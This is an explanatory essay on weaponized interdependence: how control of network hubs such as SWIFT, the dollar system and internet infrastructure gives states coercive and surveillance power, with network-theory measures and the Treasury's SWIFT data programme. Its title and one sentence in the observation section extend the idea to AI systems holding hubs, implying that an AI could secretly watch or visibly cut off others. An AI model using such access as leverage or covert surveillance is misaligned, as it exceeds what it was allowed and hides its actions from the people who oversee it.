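# Weaponized interdependence: control of network hubs as leverage, for states and for AI systems

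## What weaponized interdependence means and what it replaced

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over the central points of a shared network to coerce or spy on those who depend on it. The term comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The networks they describe carry bank messages, dollar payments, internet traffic and factory parts. Businesses built most of these networks to save time and money, and governments later discovered they could use them for coercion and spying.

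The disconnection of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012 illustrates the idea. On 15 March the Council of the European Union, in *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012), added a paragraph to its measures against Iran that forbade anyone to supply "specialised financial messaging services" to the Iranian entities on its list. In practice this meant SWIFT, the system through which banks send one another payment instructions. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would disconnect the banks concerned, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that about 30 banks were affected.

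SWIFT was an odd body to cut Iran off. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by its member banks. According to Swift's page about sanctions, they founded it in 1973 to replace the telex. It holds no money and does not control the payments that its messages describe. Yet when governments used SWIFT to press Iran over its nuclear programme, the pressure was strong enough that ending the cutoff became a main Iranian demand in the later talks.

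In research on economic coercion, the sender is the party that threatens or imposes a cut-off, and the target is the party it is aimed at. A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or other dealings that a sender imposes to punish a target or change its conduct. In 2012 the European Union, under pressure from the United States, was the sender, the Iranian government was the target, and SWIFT was the instrument. Earlier theories of economic power barely covered instruments of that kind.

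### Dependence as a source of power

Keohane and Nye (2000), in *Globalization*, define interdependence as a situation of reciprocal effects among countries, or among actors in different countries. These effects can be unpleasant. One of their examples is the Cold War balance of terror, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other within half an hour. The effects can also be unequal, and the oldest of the theories relevant here starts from inequality.

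*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argued that trade gives power to the side that could more easily do without it. Its main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the weaker countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up a fiftieth of the neighbour's imports. Stopping the trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only inconvenience the large one, so the large country can demand concessions in return for continuing it.

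Hirschman called this the influence effect. In a 2026 column for Mint, the economist Barry Eichengreen pairs it with Hirschman's "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shift its dealings towards reliable partners, so that others have less leverage over it. Eichengreen adds that the book received almost no attention when it was published. It is being used again because governments now openly do what it described.

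The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye took a more hopeful view of the subject in the 1970s. They described a world of "complex interdependence", in which firms, agencies and private groups deal across borders alongside states, no single issue dominates the others, and military force is of little use for most purposes. They accepted that a state is vulnerable to pressure from a supplier if it needs what it imports and has no ready substitute. But they thought dependence in such a world ran mostly in both directions, so a state that damaged its partner would also damage itself.

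By 2000 Keohane and Nye were writing about networks too. They called the economic ties between the United States and Japan interdependence, and reserved "globalism" for networks of many such ties spanning continents. They saw contagion as the danger of dense networks. A currency crisis that began in Thailand in July 1997 spread to South Korea and Indonesia, and before it ended Russia had defaulted on its debt and an American hedge fund had needed a rescue. They concluded that dense networks bring pervasive uncertainty, which governments and markets struggle to manage, but no one in their example was deliberately using the network as leverage.

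The Belfer Center's 2002 article *US is Not the World's Hub* argues that the United States is the world's hub only as a first approximation. New York matters for the flow of capital to emerging markets, but so do London, Frankfurt and Tokyo, and Paris matters more to Gabon than Washington does. The article draws on network theory, which holds that a central player gains most where there are "structural holes", meaning gaps in communication between the other participants that only the centre can bridge. The internet offers cheap connections that fill these gaps, so the article predicts that the centre's advantage should shrink.

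Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, took this idea further. She contrasted the chessboard, on which states manoeuvre against each other, with a web, in which many paths may connect any two points. The skill that matters in a web is finding the right partners for a task. Power on the chessboard is "power over" others, while power in a web is "power with" them, the capacity to get things done jointly.

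These writers were aware of hierarchy. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner quotes a 2009 article in which Slaughter wrote that the state with the most connections would be the central player, and that the United States had a clear edge. Drezner attributes the calm tone of this literature partly to politics. Scholars knew that networks could favour one member, but that member was the United States, which then had no economic rival, and most observers did not mind. Some scholars were less optimistic. Realists, who hold that states compete for security with no authority above them, expected more contact to mean more friction, and others found that lopsided trade undermines the peace that balanced trade supports. Drezner notes that both camps were still arguing about pairs of countries.

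### The thesis and its two conditions

Farrell and Newman reject the prediction about structural holes. They argue that exchange in the most important networks has become more concentrated over time and now flows through a few intermediaries. These intermediaries are hubs, points through which a disproportionate share of connections or flows passes. A state that can give orders to a hub has power over everyone who has to use it.

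The power takes two forms. The panopticon effect is the information gained by whoever can read what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few central watchers can observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power gained by whoever can deny or limit others' use of the hub.

The weaponized interdependence thesis has two conditions, and the first is that the network has hubs. The world oil market mostly doesn't meet this condition. Farrell and Newman point out that it has so many sellers and is so liquid that there is no single point of control. Oil is strategically vital, and countries could fight wars over it, but a state cannot weaponize the oil trade in their sense by giving an order to one company.

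The second condition is that the state must have jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to give orders to the body that runs the hub, though Farrell and Newman also allow for physical access, which matters for spying. The institutions needed are statutes that permit such orders, an agency that can draft and enforce them, and political norms that tolerate them. The European Union has SWIFT on its territory, but its financial regulation is split among many bodies and it has no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted against the Iranian banks in 2012 without American pressure. They also think the United States would have struggled to act alone against determined European opposition, so states that share authority over a hub may need each other's cooperation.

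A government can have legal power over a company based in another country. In an interview with Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Newman explains why SWIFT's Belgian headquarters gave it so little protection from Washington. A government that wants to influence a company looks for any legal channel into it. SWIFT had Americans on its board and kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia, which was enough for the United States to obtain records. The disconnection relied on European law, which applied to SWIFT because it was based in Belgium.

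The evidence for the thesis is what Farrell and Newman call a plausibility probe. They give detailed histories of two networks, SWIFT and the internet, chosen because the American position differed between them. Both histories fit the thesis. The United States and its allies together had the authority and institutions to exploit SWIFT, and they used it both to spy and to cut others off. The United States also had authority over the internet, but it had few legal means to make technology companies shut others out, so it spied a great deal and cut off almost nobody.

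The internet half of the test is less conclusive than it looks. Farrell and Newman report that successive American administrations did not want to use the internet as a chokepoint, because they believed an open network served American business and spread democracy. This case alone therefore cannot show whether the United States held back because it lacked the tools or because it lacked the wish. Drezner's volume allows for this by separating willingness from opportunity. The United States sat at the centre of world finance long before it made much use of financial sanctions, and some Treasury officials at first resisted the idea as counterproductive. The two conditions are best read as stating when a state can weaponize a network, not whether it will.

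The disagreement with Keohane and Nye is also narrower than it first appears, because the two sides consider different time spans. Farrell and Newman argue that hub networks reinforce themselves and resist disruption in the short to medium term. They accept that the networks may change over a longer period, and that states will leave once the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits. The liberal forecast that asymmetries fade could therefore still prove true for some networks, but the SWIFT case refutes the assumption that they fade quickly enough to ignore.

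### Hub power, market power and bilateral dependence

States had ways of using trade as a weapon before anyone spoke of hubs, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Market power comes from the size of a state's own economy. Foreign firms want to sell there, so the state can charge for entry or refuse it. In one of Eichengreen's examples, the Trump administration relied on market power when it used tariffs to push other countries to invest in the United States. Ordinary, or direct, sanctions also rely on market power, since the sender closes its own market to the target.

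Bilateral dependence arises when one country supplies a good that another cannot readily get elsewhere. Russia, for example, has repeatedly cut off gas to post-Soviet neighbours to win concessions, with uneven results according to Drezner. The most common legal tool for exploiting such dependence is the export control, a rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence.

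In both cases the sender withholds something of its own, whereas hub power lets it interfere in dealings between others. An Iranian bank and an Asian oil buyer, for example, can trade without American customers or goods, but they need a way to send payment messages and often a way to settle in dollars. Whoever directs those services can block or monitor the sale. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the European Union had been able to close only their own markets, Iran could have turned to other financial partners. It could not, because those partners used the same network.

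This also gives secondary sanctions their force. A secondary sanction is a penalty on a third party, often a foreign firm, for dealing with a sanctioned target. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, many of the penalties it restored fell on foreign companies, some of which might have no presence in the United States. The French finance minister protested that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet". But the companies had reason to take the penalties seriously, since a firm shut out of the dollar system loses far more than its Iranian business. Drezner judges that the secondary sanctions were effective against America's European allies, but that the Trump administration's financial sanctions drew no concessions from Iran itself.

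Hirschman's account of dependence explains part of this. A country that relies on dollar payments depends on the United States, the dependence is lopsided, and the stronger side exploits it. Eichengreen describes the 2022 measures against Russia, which froze its dollar deposits and shut it out of American correspondent banking, in these terms. The description is correct, but it leaves out how hard it is to leave a network. A country that depends on one buyer can decide on its own to look for another, at some cost, but a country that depends on a network has to find a substitute that its trading partners will also use. Those partners have no quarrel with the network and little reason to move.

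The distinction is less clear in practice. A gas pipeline is a kind of network, and a supplier that nobody can replace in the short term is a chokepoint for its customers whether or not anything flows through it. But the distinction is still useful because, as Drezner complains, commentators describe every trade dispute as "weaponized" to attract attention. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when fears that China would exploit its place in medical supply chains proved exaggerated. He also observes that the United States has used weaponized interdependence far more often than it has suffered from it.

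### Britain before 1914

The practice is older than the term. Farrell and Newman cite the decades before the First World War as a precedent, when Britain held roughly the position the United States holds now and London financed and insured much of the world's trade. They quote the historian Harold James, who writes that this gave British military planners a unique insight into where strategic goods were moving and how to interrupt them. Farrell and Newman call this kind of insight the panopticon effect.

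Britain also had a near monopoly of the communications that international trade relied on. Another historian, Nicholas Lambert, has described its extensive plans to use that position to disrupt enemy economies in wartime. Germany saw the danger in British control of the submarine telegraph cables and responded by trying to develop wireless. This account of the precedent is only a paragraph or two long and draws on other scholars' books. It shows that British officials saw the opportunity but doesn't measure what they gained from it. Still, it is evidence against the idea that hub power is a by-product of computers or peculiar to American policy.

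## Why global networks grow hubs

Network theory describes a network as nodes connected by ties. A node is a participant or a place, such as a bank or an internet exchange, and a tie carries money, information or goods between two nodes. The theory offers several explanations of why exchange among many nodes ends up passing through a few of them.

### Measuring a hub

The simplest measure of a node's importance is its degree, the number of ties it has. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. It is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the share of each pair's shortest paths that run through the node. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) associates degree with access, and betweenness with brokerage, the ability to filter or control what passes between others.

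If ten banks all need to exchange payment instructions, connecting every pair directly takes 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while connecting each bank to a central hub takes only ten. If a direct link fails, the two banks it joined can still pass messages through any of the other eight, but if the hub fails, all 45 pairs lose contact.

Degree hardly distinguishes the two arrangements, since each bank has nine ties in the first and the hub has ten in the second. Betweenness does distinguish them, because a bank in the first arrangement lies between no other banks and scores 0, while the hub lies between every pair and scores 45. Betweenness therefore fits denial of access better than degree does. The hub can cut a bank off from all nine partners by closing one link, whereas isolating that bank without a hub would take nine separate refusals.

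A node with very few ties can still cut others off. If five banks use one local clearing house, five use another, and a single intermediary connects the two houses, that intermediary has only two ties but stands between all 25 pairs of banks that have one member in each group.

A known weakness of betweenness, as Abeltino and colleagues point out, is that it counts only the shortest paths. If the ten banks with a central hub also keep an old line to each neighbour, they form a ring. The hub still lies on two-thirds of the shortest paths, but losing it cuts off no bank, since messages can travel around the ring through at most four other banks. A variant called flow betweenness includes longer routes and accounts for how much each can carry, which is limited by the tie with the least capacity. The old lines help a target only if they can handle its traffic.

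### Preferential attachment

Preferential attachment is the tendency of newcomers to connect to nodes that already have many ties. The physicists Barabási and Albert used it in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999) to explain how hubs arise in a growing network. Their examples include new web pages, which tend to link to pages that are already popular, and new scientific papers, which tend to cite papers that others already cite. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces the idea to earlier models of "cumulative advantage", one of them from 1976.

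Their model starts with a few nodes. At each step, a new node joins and forms m ties to existing nodes, and the chance that it connects to a given node is proportional to the number of ties that node already has.

This rule determines how fast a node grows. After t steps the network has about mt ties, and since every tie has two ends, the nodes' tie counts add up to about 2mt. A node with k ties therefore attracts each new tie with probability of about k/(2mt). Each newcomer makes m ties, so the node gains about k/(2t) ties per step on average. So when the network grows by 1%, each existing node's ties grow by about half a percent. A node that joined at step s with m ties will have about m√(t/s) ties at step t.

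With m = 2, the formula gives these expected numbers of ties:

| Node joined at step | Ties at step 10,000 | Ties at step 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 5,000 | about 2.8 | about 5.7 |

The average node has about four ties at either date. At step 10,000 the first node has fifty times as many, only because it arrived early. Between the two dates it gains 200 ties while the node from step 100 gains 20, so the gap between them widens even though the ratio stays at ten to one.

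Barabási and Albert also checked whether growth and a preference for well-connected nodes were both necessary. When new nodes attached at random, nodes with very many ties practically vanished. When ties kept forming among a fixed number of nodes, every node eventually connected to every other.

The model explains unequal numbers of ties better than it explains the dominance of one node. At step 10,000 the first node has ties to about one node in fifty. By step 1,000,000 it would have 2,000 ties, but to only one node in five hundred. Something stronger must explain why nearly every bank uses a single service.

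### Do real networks follow power laws?

The model also predicts that the share of nodes with k ties falls in proportion to 1/k³, so nodes with 20 ties are one-eighth as common as nodes with 10. This is a power law, meaning that the share falls as a fixed power of k, and physicists call networks that follow one "scale-free". In a randomly wired network, the share falls much faster and there are almost no hubs. Barabási and Albert reported power laws in data on film actors, web pages, scientific citations and the electricity grid of the western United States, and expected to find them in many other networks.

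Statisticians doubted the evidence because researchers had often declared a power law after plotting their data on logarithmic scales and seeing a roughly straight line. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) applied stricter tests to 24 data sets that others had conjectured to follow power laws, ranging from city populations to earthquakes. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, and the tests firmly ruled out the other seven, including links to websites. Most of the 17 were still ambiguous, because a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, looks almost the same over realistic ranges. The tests excluded a log-normal in only one of the 24 cases.

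Broido and Clauset (2018) extended the dispute to 927 network data sets in *Scale-free networks are rare*. They found the strongest evidence of scale-free structure in 4% of them and the weakest in 52%. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) replied in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* that real data always contain noise, and that scale-free networks are much less rare under a definition that allows deviations from a pure power law. A later finding falls between these positions. According to *A spliced preferential attachment model for degree distributions in networks* (2025), Lee and colleagues showed in 2024 that in many networks most of the distribution follows a power law, but the very largest nodes have fewer ties than that law implies.

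Farrell and Newman don't take a side, because their thesis requires only that some nodes be far better connected than others, which the data support. Broido and Clauset, who are sceptical of power laws, still found that the networks in their collection generally had heavy-tailed distributions, meaning that nodes with very many links are far more common than they would be if links were random. The network scientist Petter Holme, cited in *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025), has also argued that a heavy tail matters more than passing the power-law test. In the May 2006 map of the internet that Clauset and colleagues used, each node was an autonomous system, a block of the internet that handles its own routing. The average system had 5.63 neighbours and the best-connected had 2,583, about 460 times as many.

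Unequal degree is still weaker evidence than the thesis needs. Farrell and Newman rely largely on studies showing that degree is highly skewed in trade, banking and the internet. But as Broido and Clauset note, the degree distribution only modestly constrains a network's overall structure. If ten banks each belonged to the same two hubs, each hub would have ten ties, but losing one hub would not cut off any bank. Showing that a hub is a chokepoint requires evidence about alternative routes, which has to come from the history of each network.

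### Accidents and attacks

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examines what happens to such a network when its hubs fail. It compares a scale-free network with a randomly wired one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 ties, by removing nodes and measuring the average length of the shortest path between those that remain.

Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average path length in the scale-free network. Most of its nodes have only a few ties, so a random failure rarely hits an important one. Removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled the average path length. In the randomly wired network, both kinds of removal had about the same effect, because its nodes all had similar numbers of ties. As more of the best-connected nodes were removed, the scale-free network fell apart after losing about 18% of its nodes, and the random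 one after about 28%.

They then ran the same test on a map of the internet with 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing 2.5% of the systems at random did not change the path length. Removing the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 systems, more than tripled it, and the network broke into fragments when around 3% were removed this way.

These results fit the toy case of the ten banks, but a sanction works differently. Albert and colleagues removed hubs entirely, which hurts every user, whereas a government that weaponizes a hub usually wants it to keep working for everyone except the target. Breaking up the internet also required removing well over a hundred systems, more than a government could easily reach with one order. And the simulation describes only the short term, because the surviving nodes couldn't form new ties. The finding about accidents may be more relevant here. A network with hubs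 works well day to day, so its users have little reason to pay for spare routes before someone deliberately closes the main one.

### Why businesses build around a centre

Farrell and Newman add economic causes that favour a single centre more strongly than preferential attachment does. The first is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging system that reaches 5,000 banks is more useful to a new member than an equally good one that reaches 50.

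Returns to scale often let the largest provider charge the least, because once it has paid for secure computers, software and staff, each additional message costs it little. A hub also reduces the number of links that users need. An eleventh bank needs one new link instead of ten, and a 101st needs one instead of a hundred. The operators of central nodes also learn more because they see more of the network's activity, and others connect to them partly to share in that knowledge.

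Once a hub exists, users find it hard to leave, an effect called lock-in. In the ten-bank example, suppose a rival opens a cheaper, faster hub. A bank that moves there alone can reach none of its nine partners, so it stays, and so does every other bank that reasons the same way. The rival has to persuade many of them to move together. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, which has resisted competitors with ostensibly better or more private products because one person, or even a medium-sized group, loses out by switching unless everyone else does too.

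None of this determines which country the hub will be in. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs are concentrated in the United States and other rich economies partly because the latest wave of globalization came when Western firms dominated the relevant technologies. Arriving early is also a major advantage in the preferential attachment model.

### The growth of SWIFT

The history of SWIFT shows these causes at work, though the network began with a deliberate decision. For much of the postwar period only a few banks dealt across borders, and they sent instructions over public telegraph and telex lines, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system, MARTI, which it hoped to sell to others. European banks and the bank's American rivals feared depending on a competitor's system, so a group of them built SWIFT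 as a shared one. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

The banks thus created SWIFT partly to avoid depending on somebody else's hub. Its success was uncertain for much of the 1970s. It carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

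The number of members grew 22-fold over this period, while the number of possible pairs among them grew nearly 500-fold, from about 125,000 to about 60 million. This faster growth in possible connections illustrates the network effect. A system of direct links would have needed a separate link for each pair.

Regulation also helped hubs grow. SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French postal operator, saying it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held "a monopolistic position in the market for international payment message transfer" and had to open its membership. The ruling stopped SWIFT from using its monopoly to exclude its members' competitors, but it also brought in more institutions, which made SWIFT even harder to do without. By about 2000 nearly all major financial institutions used it.

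SWIFT is a poor match for preferential attachment in the strict sense, because its founders designed a centre from the beginning and only its membership grew. But it is a strong case for Farrell and Newman's economic argument, since they describe its dominance as an accident. The founders had wanted a closed society of banks with common standards.

### The internet's cables, exchanges and platforms

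The internet is a harder test, because its engineers intended it to have no centre. Telephone calls ran through switchboards, but the internet's protocols let computers find another route when one is blocked. In the 1990s many activists and politicians, including President Clinton, believed this made the internet practically impossible to control.

But internet traffic has to travel over physical infrastructure. According to a 2013 report cited by Farrell and Newman, about 300 undersea cables carried 97% of intercontinental internet traffic. That is many compared with one SWIFT, but a region may depend on only a few cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. On land, most domestic traffic in the United States and Europe passes through internet exchange points, where service providers hand traffic to one another,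 and many of these are in major cities. This concentration also makes the internet attractive for surveillance.

A second kind of concentration arose among companies. Facebook, Google and Amazon benefited from network effects, and Google's users also supplied data that improved its services and attracted advertisers. American law contributed through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protected companies from liability for what their users posted, so a site could accept contributions from enormous numbers of people without checking each one. China kept these companies out and developed its own. Farrell and Newman think this was possible only because its government used powers that small states and liberal democracies mostly lack.

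They repeat an estimate that 70% of global web traffic goes through Amazon's cloud computing business in Northern Virginia, but this figure deserves little weight. It comes from a 2016 magazine article whose headline makes the claim about Loudoun County, where the traffic could pass through many companies' data centres. The broader case for concentration doesn't depend on the estimate. The internet is still less centralized than bank messaging, though, because it has several kinds of hub under different owners, and a user who loses one may still have the others.

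### Why oil has no central point

The world oil market lacks these causes, and it has no single point of control. A barrel of oil is worth the same to a refinery whether its supplier has two other customers or two hundred, so no network effect draws buyers towards one seller. A buyer can also change supplier without needing its trading partners to move with it. If ten refineries can each buy from ten producers and one producer refuses to sell, every refinery still has nine to choose from, although it may pay more.

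Large producers can move the oil price, and a country with few pipelines or ports may depend on one neighbour. Tankers also pass through narrow straits such as Hormuz, but blocking one takes ships, mines or missiles rather than a legal order.

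## Seeing what passes through a hub

The panopticon effect is the information gained by reading what passes through a hub. It is large because a hub's records cover far more than any single user's. In the ten-bank example, the hub carries messages between 45 pairs of banks, and each bank knows about only nine of those pairs. The gap widens as a network grows. In SWIFT, each member belongs to only about one in 5,500 of the possible pairs.

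A hub's records can also connect transactions recorded by different users. Suppose a donor in Madrid pays a trading company in Istanbul, and the company then pays a supplier in Beirut through a different pair of banks. Each pair of banks has a record of only its own payment. Someone with records of both payments can see a possible route from Madrid to Beirut, even without ever having dealt with the donor, the company or the supplier.

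Farrell and Newman point out that private companies collect most of the information. Banks keep searchable archives and mobile phones work as sensors, so a government that can tap these sources may learn far more than its own agents could. It can use the information to counter an adversary's moves or prepare for negotiations.

### How the US Treasury got SWIFT's records

Governments took an interest in SWIFT's records well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked for access to trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, arguing that it carried messages much as a telephone company carries calls, and that the authorities should question the banks at either end of a payment. Lenny Schrank, a former head of SWIFT, later recalled that this was when its managers began to "think the unthinkable", that governments might want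 the data.

American investigators also failed to get information from SWIFT before 2001. In the interview with Krugman, Farrell recounts that Robert Mueller, later the director of the FBI, tried to subpoena SWIFT. SWIFT turned to its friends in the US Treasury, which at the time thought it should protect the financial system from the country's own security agencies.

The Treasury reversed its position after the attacks of September 2001. It concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT and set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program to search the messages for payments connected with terrorism. SWIFT was in a weak position to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its messages in Virginia. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the American copy held all the relevant messages until the end of 2009, so American subpoenas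 could reach even payment messages between two banks outside the United States.

The programme stayed secret until June 2006, when the *New York Times* revealed it. Some European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but the Treasury kept its access. On 1 January 2010, SWIFT began processing messages in separate European Union and United States zones. The Treasury could no longer get all the data it wanted from Virginia, so it needed an agreement with the EU.

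The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement. The Obama administration sent senior officials to argue for the programme, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner. Parliament approved a revised agreement in July 2010. According to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*, it did so on condition that Europol, the EU's police agency, could block data from going to the Americans. Farrell and Newman think the dominant group in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared what it found. Still, because the data had been moved, the Treasury now had to negotiate for records it could previously demand.

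### What the searches found

Under the agreement, the Treasury normally sends a monthly request for certain types of message from certain regions. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and SWIFT then hands over the data. Analysts may search the data only for people or organizations they already have reason to connect with terrorism. Overseers from SWIFT and the European Commission check every search. The system deletes messages after five years unless an analyst has extracted them.

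Between December 2018 and November 2021, analysts ran 29,807 searches, about 828 a month. The overseers blocked 114 of them. About half had search terms that were too broad or contained errors, such as a misspelt name or two transposed digits in an account number. In the other half, the subject's connection to terrorism was too remote.

European authorities asked the Treasury for 508 searches over the same period. The Treasury could not process 44 of these because the requests did not show a sufficient link to terrorism. The other 464 produced leads in 262 cases and found nothing in 202. The successful searches yielded 47,845 leads, and the Treasury sent Europe another 10,884 on its own initiative.

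These totals may overstate how productive the programme has been. A lead is a summary of a single transaction that seems relevant to an investigation, so one suspect with a busy account can generate many. One report to Europol contained 507. Investigators cannot use leads as evidence in a criminal trial, so they have to find other evidence, and the Treasury does not track how often they succeed. The Treasury complained to the European Commission that European authorities often failed to tell it whether the leads had been useful.

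Individual cases show the benefit more clearly. After a gunman attacked Vienna in 2020, the Treasury gave Austrian police and Europol 237 leads about him. In a Dutch case, 502 leads linked supposedly humanitarian payments by ten non-profit organizations to groups abroad. French police used the data against a network that bought anonymous prepaid coupons in tobacco shops and converted them into cryptocurrency to finance al-Qaeda. They made 29 arrests.

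The Treasury supplied these examples, however, and they do not show how far the police would have got without SWIFT's data. The European Commission's reviewers, who also saw classified cases, considered the programme a "key and efficient instrument". In 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American watchdog, found that it had significant value for counterterrorism. The data probably help investigators follow networks they already suspect. The public evidence is much weaker on how many attacks the programme has prevented.

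The Vienna case also shows why the Treasury wants old messages. An investigator who learns a suspect's name today can look up payments from years before, when nobody had a reason to watch that person. A joint European and American assessment in 2013 concluded that keeping the data for less than five years would cause a significant loss of insight.

### Watching the internet

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a similar advantage on the internet. After September 2001 the Bush administration began a surveillance programme called STELLARWIND, which Justice Department lawyers eventually found illegal. Other programmes replaced it.

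Under PRISM, the government could legally compel technology companies to hand over records about non-Americans. Backbone collection, which the NSA calls "upstream", copies traffic in transit. Carriers such as AT&T, whose equipment also handles other companies' communications, cooperated with the NSA. The agency gathered more data at internet exchange points and where undersea cables come ashore. This allowed it to read traffic between Google's data centres without Google's knowledge.

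Former NSA director Michael Hayden said of the American technology industry, "This is a home game for us." European agencies also spied on foreigners, and sometimes on each other, but they had fewer hubs at home and relied heavily on what the Americans chose to share.

The United States rarely used the same companies to cut anyone off. Its sanctions applied to technology firms, but it made exceptions so that firms could help keep the internet open in Iran. During the Iranian protests of 2009, an American official asked Twitter to postpone a temporary shutdown because protesters were using the service. Even this request was controversial, and officials did not publicly repeat it. The government also had an implicit veto over ICANN, the organization that manages internet domain names. It treated the veto mainly as protection against a takeover by other governments, and gave it up in 2016.

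According to Farrell and Newman, Washington lacked the legal means to exclude users because it had promised to leave online business largely free of government control. Its support for open networks also held it back, because pressing a company to shut out a foreign population would have undermined the American case against censorship elsewhere.

### Why reading and cutting off need different institutions

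To read a hub's traffic, a government needs either a legal order for records a company already holds or access to the cables, along with the means to store and search the results. The NSA had all of these. To cut users off, a government needs the power to make a company refuse customers, and officials who can decide whom to exclude and punish companies that disobey. The Treasury's sanctions office had this power over banks, but no American agency had comparable power over internet companies. European privacy laws limit the data that internet companies may collect or keep, which leaves European governments less to read.

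The Treasury's change of mind about SWIFT is better evidence that institutions matter than the internet case, where it is hard to tell a lack of power from a lack of will. SWIFT was already a dominant hub before the attacks, but the Treasury was shielding it from investigators. Once the Treasury wanted the records for itself, it stopped shielding SWIFT, and the American government gained access. The attacks may also have made SWIFT less willing to fight a subpoena, so the Treasury's change of mind may not fully explain that access.

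### What the observer cannot see

A payment message can contain names, addresses, account numbers, amounts and dates, but these do not show why someone sent the money. In the example from Madrid, the trading company may have paid its Beirut supplier from its ordinary income. The two payments are a reason to investigate whether they are connected.

Searching for unknown suspects is harder still, because terrorist payments are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million payments finance terrorism, and a program flags 99% of these and only 0.1% of innocent payments. It will catch 99 of the 100, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the flagged payments will finance terrorism. Starting with a known suspect avoids most of this problem, but may miss people nobody suspects.

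A search that finds nothing is also ambiguous. The Treasury told the European Commission that a suspect may have stopped using a particular provider, or may not use the formal financial system. Cash does not pass through SWIFT, and the Treasury does not request data from the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for euro payments within Europe.

Encryption also limits internet surveillance. Only someone with the key can read an encrypted message, so the protection depends on who holds the key. If a message is encrypted only between a user and an email provider, someone tapping the cable cannot read it, but the provider can, and a government can order the provider to hand it over. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient have the keys, so neither the cable operator nor the provider can read the text.

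The provider has to deliver even encrypted messages, so it usually knows which accounts are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange. An observer on the cable can usually see which computers are connected, though users can hide part of this by routing traffic through intermediaries. Encryption therefore hides what people say better than it hides whom they contact, and those contacts account for much of the value of a hub's records. SWIFT conceals even less, since the Treasury receives messages in a form that its analysts can search by name.

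Targets who know about the surveillance can try to avoid it. The Treasury will not publish detailed figures on the volume of data it receives, because it fears that terrorists could work out which message types and regions the programme covers and avoid them. But more than a decade after the *New York Times* exposed the programme, over half of the searches the Treasury ran for European authorities still produced leads. Some targets were evidently careless, ill-informed or unable to manage without banks.

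### Secret observation and visible denial

Observation, unlike denial, can stay secret because a copied message still arrives, and neither the sender nor the recipient notices. The Treasury read SWIFT's records for more than four years before a newspaper exposed the programme. PRISM became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. In both cases, users learned of the surveillance through these disclosures because the services themselves gave no sign of it.

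A government can act on what it learns from a hub and still keep its surveillance secret. When American officials pass leads from SWIFT's data to countries outside the EU, they generally do not mention the source. Europeans can ask whether the Treasury has respected their data protection rights, but it will not tell them whether it holds their data. Discovery becomes more likely as more people handle the information, or when a target realizes that its opponent knows too much.

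A bank that loses access to SWIFT finds out as soon as its messages stop going through. Whoever cut it off might hide their identity or blame a fault, but they cannot hide the loss of service. If they want concessions, they also have to tell the bank what to do to get the service back. The bank can then protest, look for another route or retaliate, whereas a bank that does not know it is being watched has no particular reason to do any of these things. The same difference would apply to an AI system with access to a hub.

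Denying a target access to a hub also makes the target harder to observe. Once a bank leaves SWIFT, its messages no longer appear in SWIFT's records, so a government that cuts it off loses a source of information about it.

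## Cutting banks off from messaging and from the dollar

A government can cut a bank off from international payments by blocking its access to the network that carries payment instructions, or by stopping the transfers that move the money. These methods work through different companies and different laws, though news reports often confuse them. Stopping the transfers usually does more damage.

### One payment from Istanbul to Jakarta

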